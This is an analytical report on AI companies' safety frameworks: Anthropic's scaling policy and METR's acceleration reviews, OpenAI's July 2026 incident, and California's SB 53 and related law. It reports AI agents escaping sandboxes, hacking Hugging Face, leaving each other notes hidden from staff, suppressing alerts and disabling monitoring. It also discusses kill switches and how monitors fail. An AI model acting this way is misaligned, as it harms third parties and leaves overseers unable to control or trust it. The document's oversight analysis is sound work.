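The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its parameters.

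Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". If Anthropic could not get the next level's safeguards ready in time, it had to pause training or delay release.

"Acceptable" was as vague in Anthropic's policy as in other frameworks, but the promise to pause was fairly testable. Anyone who knew that a model had reached ASL-3 without its safeguards in place could check whether Anthropic had paused. However, Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a level, which was the weak point.

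The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping with biological or similar weapons. Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 requirements and still release the model, so the case didn't test whether it would pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use, the company released *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

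| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards for a dangerous model are not ready | Do not train or deploy it | No promise to pause unilaterally |
| Safety levels | The basis for required safeguards | Notes in an appendix |
| Strictest measures | Binding on Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for safety work | Safeguards attached to each level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic updates |
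| Outside checks | Roughly annual reviews of whether it followed its procedures | External review of published risk reports |

Under the new version, Anthropic must therefore disclose more but has weaker obligations to act. Version 3.2, from April 2026, strengthened the outside checks. According to Anthropic's changelog, it lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

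### Karnofsky's explanation and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, thinks it gave Anthropic the wrong incentive. He wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). A company's staff have a strong reason not to find a model dangerous if that finding can halt the company's main business. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

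GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as one of two justifications. The main one was a collective action problem, since the risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

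Biased judgment and competition require different remedies. If biased judgment had been the only problem, Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside evaluator decide when a model had reached a threshold. That would not have helped with competition, because an unbiased finding would still have stopped only Anthropic. The justification for removing the pause therefore depends mainly on the competitive argument.

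Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, argues that Anthropic withdrew a promise when it became hard to keep. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Other critics add that if the pause had always depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have written that condition into the policy from the start.

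Defenders of the change answer that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair defence against a charge of deception, but a much weaker answer to anyone who relied on the policy for protection, because a company is most likely to revise a promise when keeping it would hurt the company most. Less than nine months passed between version 3.0 and the announcement that Anthropic had met the research threshold.

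A numerical limit is not much safer if the company can reinterpret it. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

### A doubling in the pace of research

The threshold that Anthropic met concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, models could gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test them or prepare safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the wording of the current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

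Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has actually seen without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than, say, more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

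This is unusually exact for a frontier threshold, and Google DeepMind dropped a similar figure from its framework. Applying Anthropic's wording still takes a good deal of judgment, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

Doubling the pace of progress is also a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much higher. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Call the rates of improvement from these two sources *s* and *c*. If *c* stays the same, doubling the total requires *s* to rise to

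2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old value. Better methods would have to arrive three times as fast if the two sources had contributed equally, and 2.5 times as fast if methods had contributed twice as much as computing power.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model, experiments and labour matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods *k* times as fast therefore takes *k*² times the labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for *k*, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, and gets 4 to 9 times the labour. As the easy ideas run out, this rises to perhaps ten times.

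Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match is weak confirmation, because people are poor judges of their own speed-up and the square-root model is a rough guess. But if Cotra is even roughly right, a threshold meant as an early warning applies only after AI has transformed the work of the people who would have to respond.

### A factor of 1.97

METR, the evaluator that compared companies' frameworks, had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used AI, and METR criticized its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration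 before full automation.

Anthropic revised the threshold before its next assessment, the August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, the company reported that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic had also written that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

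METR was right about this. The public statement of "less than 2" was accurate, but the figure was 1.97, only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A reader who saw only the public statement could reasonably have assumed the figure was 1.3.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR therefore objected mainly to how Anthropic had described a close judgement.

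### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published the review on November 5 alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based only on the internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, but the terms gave it complete control, including the power to veto publication.

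For the larger study, a METR team worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this arrangement "employee-like access" and says it is meant to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands.

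METR's main measure was an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
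| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

These results cannot settle whether the pace has doubled, because the interval for the main estimate extends well above and below 2. Whether Anthropic had met the threshold therefore depends on how it treats uncertainty. If the best estimate must reach 2, then 1.9 falls just short. If the data need only be compatible with a doubling, Anthropic had met the threshold. If the data must rule out anything less than a doubling, it was far from meeting it. A threshold meant as a warning should lean towards caution, but Anthropic could make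 the choice much less arbitrary by fixing it in advance.

METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is progress without significant help from AI. METR's comparison therefore understates the acceleration under the policy's definition if AI was already helping in 2025, and overstates it if Anthropic's fastest period without AI was quicker than METR's average.

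METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That would still meet the policy's threshold, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra, who works for METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

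### What the redactions hide

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information "could accelerate" other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern in a study of how to develop AI faster. But the information is also commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which it would have removed anyway.

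The missing material bears directly on the threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress is also missing. Without it, readers cannot assess for themselves whether the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration, as the policy requires.

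Even the published estimate depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at the release of Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the internal models' scores are included.

METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, information that Anthropic's public risk report in August did not include. They still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR describes much of the withheld evidence as open to several interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that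 Congress subpoena the unredacted report.

### The announcement of November 10

In its first filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of current ones.

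The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns only that model, while the later one concerns the company's overall direction. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

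Allowing the company to act on expectations makes sense because benchmark results appear only after the research behind them is finished. A company that waited for proof of a doubling would respond months late. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted evidence from METR's study, including forecasts for future models.

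The announcement gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold before the evidence was conclusive, which it would have been less likely to do if the declaration had required a pause. But the declaration also placed little burden on Anthropic and may have been useful to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees AI-accelerated research as the company's core business plan. If he is right, Anthropic has less reason to hide an acceleration from investors than it had under the old policy.

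### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or delay a release. The company wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Its policy's plans for this situation include an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. They also include ambitious security research and systematic assessments of its models' alignment, using adversarial tests and methods that examine a model's internals.

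Anthropic's most testable plan is for its internal testing to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. An auditor could compare the results if both teams had the same models and similar time. Most of the other plans have no pass mark, and Anthropic can change the roadmap. In April 2026, after launching its "moonshot" research projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

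Monitoring also needs outside tests, because an AI system that evades monitoring could also distort the records. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work. Repeating that exercise on the "eyes on everything" system would show how much that system misses. If the system misses a lot, Anthropic is supposed to describe its progress and findings in its risk reports, subject to external review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

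## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and California's law on safety frameworks

In July 2026, OpenAI's safeguards failed when AI agents it was evaluating broke into another company's systems. No such failure had occurred when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. By the time of OpenAI's incident, a California law, SB 53, allowed the state to fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so OpenAI's exact promises mattered.

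### The break-in

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

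A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. The agents had been misusing an internal service, which failed on July 4. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day and announced the break-in on July 21.

By then, the agents had been cooperating for months, leaving each other notes that employees did not know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its riskiest work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which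 models used tools.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, warning that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But the framework does not promise that a sandbox will contain a model.

| Commitment in the framework | What the July incident shows |
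|---|---|
| Strong safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal deployment, if a model has High hacking ability | Possibly nothing, since an evaluation may not count as deployment |
| A halt to development if a model has Critical hacking ability and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards | A breach only if the research model was Critical and OpenAI carried on |
| A review of safeguards if evidence suggests they are not working | OpenAI carried one out afterwards |

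The strongest case for a breach concerns the halt. A model can count as Critical if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The July agents came close to this, since they chose their own target. But the framework lets OpenAI decide whether Hugging Face was "hardened" and whether the attack was new. In September OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model, so it evidently did not consider the July model Critical.

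The break-in also caused nothing on the scale of the "severe harm" that the framework is meant to prevent. So although it strongly suggests that OpenAI's containment and monitoring were inadequate, it is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its framework.

OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, eleven days after warning that Astra might have reached that level, it was still promising the update. OpenAI missed its own expectation but did not break a commitment, because it had written that it expected to make the update in time, not that it would.

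### Two pauses and a 35-second stop

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

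OpenAI also set time limits for its monitoring. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On September 20 an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. If the August rule covered this alert, OpenAI detected the activity well within the limit but paused the job about two hours late. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

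On November 18, OpenAI restated its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models now go through research, staff use and public release, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before a model enters the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier than research because the model can then access the internet and OpenAI's internal messages and source code.

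| Commitment | How someone could show a failure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model output stops within 35 seconds of an order | Time a series of halts | When someone must give the order |
| Frontier training has no live internet access | Find one connection | Whether anyone would notice it |
| A safety review comes before wider use | Ask for the record of the review | What result is good enough |
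| A safety case, or something close to one, supports further training | Ask for the document | How strong the evidence must be |

The stop time is the most exact of these. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any model running on the company's research infrastructure. The system acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops. The 35 seconds come from a delay in rechecking each job's permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero.

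Anyone with access to this system can test it with a stopwatch, and it fails if a halt takes 36 seconds. By the rule of three, about 300 halts without a slow one would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% exceed the limit. The halts should be unannounced, and some should come when the system is busiest. No observation could show that a company had broken a promise to "maintain human oversight". OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping that promise throughout June 2026, since it employed people to oversee its models and they could switch the machines off.

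### What the stop time leaves out

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene. In September, the stop came two and a half hours after the human check began. Control Room would have saved most of that time if staff spent it finding and shutting down the right job, but almost none if they spent most of it deciding what to do.

In the July incident, the switch would have been useless for months because nobody knew there was anything to stop. METR reported in October that outside testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring.

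Halting a model also does not undo what it has already done, such as copying another company's files or starting a program on that company's computers. A large group of agents can do a lot even in 35 seconds. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem, and if each took an action every ten seconds, the group would take 35,000 actions before the halt. Drills on cooperative models may also be misleading. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

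A better measure would be the time from an agent's first forbidden action to the end of its activity. OpenAI could measure this in the tests where it has its strongest models attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models escaped strengthened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these failures. It could also report how many of the attempts its monitors caught and how long they took to catch them, and set a pass mark for both before the next round of tests.

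Detection takes a lot of computing power, which is another reason to measure it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company in a hurry could save much of that by monitoring fewer models, without changing its measured stop time.

### How SB 53 makes a company's words enforceable

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises it for employees of AI companies. The act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

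A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and uses outside experts. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This duty is relevant to the July incident because the agents involved never left the research stage.

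All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exception probably does not cover the July incident, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct was deceptive. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on July 5, the 15-day deadline was July 20, the day before its public announcement.

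Under the law's most unusual provision, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes whatever safety standard the company has published a legal duty, although the law doesn't set the standard itself.

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The designated framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal models only "in some cases" where they might circumvent oversight. The July model might therefore fall outside that framework's scope.

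Much of the document is hard to violate. For example, OpenAI commits to keeping risks within "acceptable levels" but doesn't give a probability. One sentence is more concrete: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress means outgoing network connections, which the July agents used to reach Hugging Face. Even so, the state would struggle to prove a breach if the sandbox and restrictions existed and the agents got around them. It would have a much stronger case if OpenAI had run some models without either.

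### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises in its framework to stop a dangerous model within 35 seconds, another promises to "intervene promptly", and both take ten minutes. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the law penalizes the company whose promise was easier for the public to check. This gives companies a reason to remove specific numbers from their frameworks.

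OpenAI's documents fit this pattern. The 35-second figure appears in material it published in the autumn but not in the framework it designated for SB 53. That may be because the framework came out earlier, in May. Checking the next version for the figure will be a fairer test. OpenAI has committed to assessing the framework at least once a year and to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

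The incentive exists but is probably small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. A fine that small also cannot force a company to keep an expensive promise. SB 53 also penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that left its stop time out of its framework but misstated it elsewhere might still be fined.

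Legislators could remove most of the incentive to be vague by requiring developers to publish specific figures but letting them choose those figures. Every large developer would have to publish a stop time, a detection rate for planted incidents and the results of its latest drill. A company could choose a lenient figure, but everyone would see it, and omitting it would be a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, partly does this by requiring more detailed frameworks than California does.

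Outside checks would help too. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, California's legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. On this point, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois has since approved a law that requires outside evaluation. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes that requirement.

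### SB 53 scored against ten general principles

In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scored SB 53 against ten general AI principles on a four-level scale that starts at 0. Other researchers have scored companies' frameworks in much the same way.

| Score | Principles |
|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Security, transparency, cooperation |
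| 1 (vague) | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design, reliability |
| 0 (absent) | Data stewardship, explainability |

The scores total 11 out of 30. The list was good at finding omissions. Under safety, the analysis shows that the law does not require real-time monitoring, and a lack of such monitoring turned out to be OpenAI's main weakness six months later. The analysis also shows that the law does not require audits, adversarial testing or shutdown controls, and does not address automation bias. Someone who read only SB 53 and the companies' frameworks could easily overlook these gaps.

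The list was much less useful for judging what the law does contain. The analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", which understates the law, because California can fine a company for not carrying out those intentions. None of the ten principles covers whether a published promise is exact enough to enforce, so the analysis doesn't list companies' incentive to write vague promises among the main gaps. It doesn't list the size of the fines either.

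The principles also get equal space regardless of how closely they relate to catastrophe. SB 53 scores 0 on data stewardship partly because it does not protect intellectual property in training data. Adding that protection would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, though its absence may be a serious omission from AI law in general. A legislator could raise the score by adding rules on copyright and explanations without changing anything about monitoring.

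### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in other ways. Kodama and Chen set out the code's terms alongside those of California's law.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
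| Training that brings a developer within the rules | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, under the AI Act |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Expected for each new frontier model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" |

The code is stricter on the problems the July incident exposed. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Its security goal must cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Evaluators should have "adequate" time with a model before release, which is vague, but the code also recommends a minimum of 20 working days, which can be checked.

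The European code still leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its approach under the code, so Europeans and Californians get the same document, which refers to "acceptable levels" of risk without defining them. The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin in August 2026, a month after the break-in.

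### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main claims: that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance under state law because they could endanger the public, institutions and critical infrastructure, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the practices.

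The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. If other companies have the same problem, that is relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI told the public its work was safer than it was.

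Neither the nuisance claim nor the deception claim requires proof that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its framework. A nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so careful drafting of a framework protects a company less than it does under SB 53. In a deception claim, vague reassurance can count against a company if the public reasonably took it to mean more than the company was doing. But "public nuisance" is at least as vague as any AI principle, and no developer could have worked out from it in advance how much monitoring was enough.

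The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). More than a year before the attack, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described models bypassing sandboxes and monitoring, which gives the state's argument some support. Foreseeing a type of failure is different from foreseeing this particular attack, but a court may well ask why OpenAI did not monitor all its tests of hacking ability. If that passage in the framework helps the state win, other companies' lawyers may want to describe such dangers less candidly, even though SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess them.
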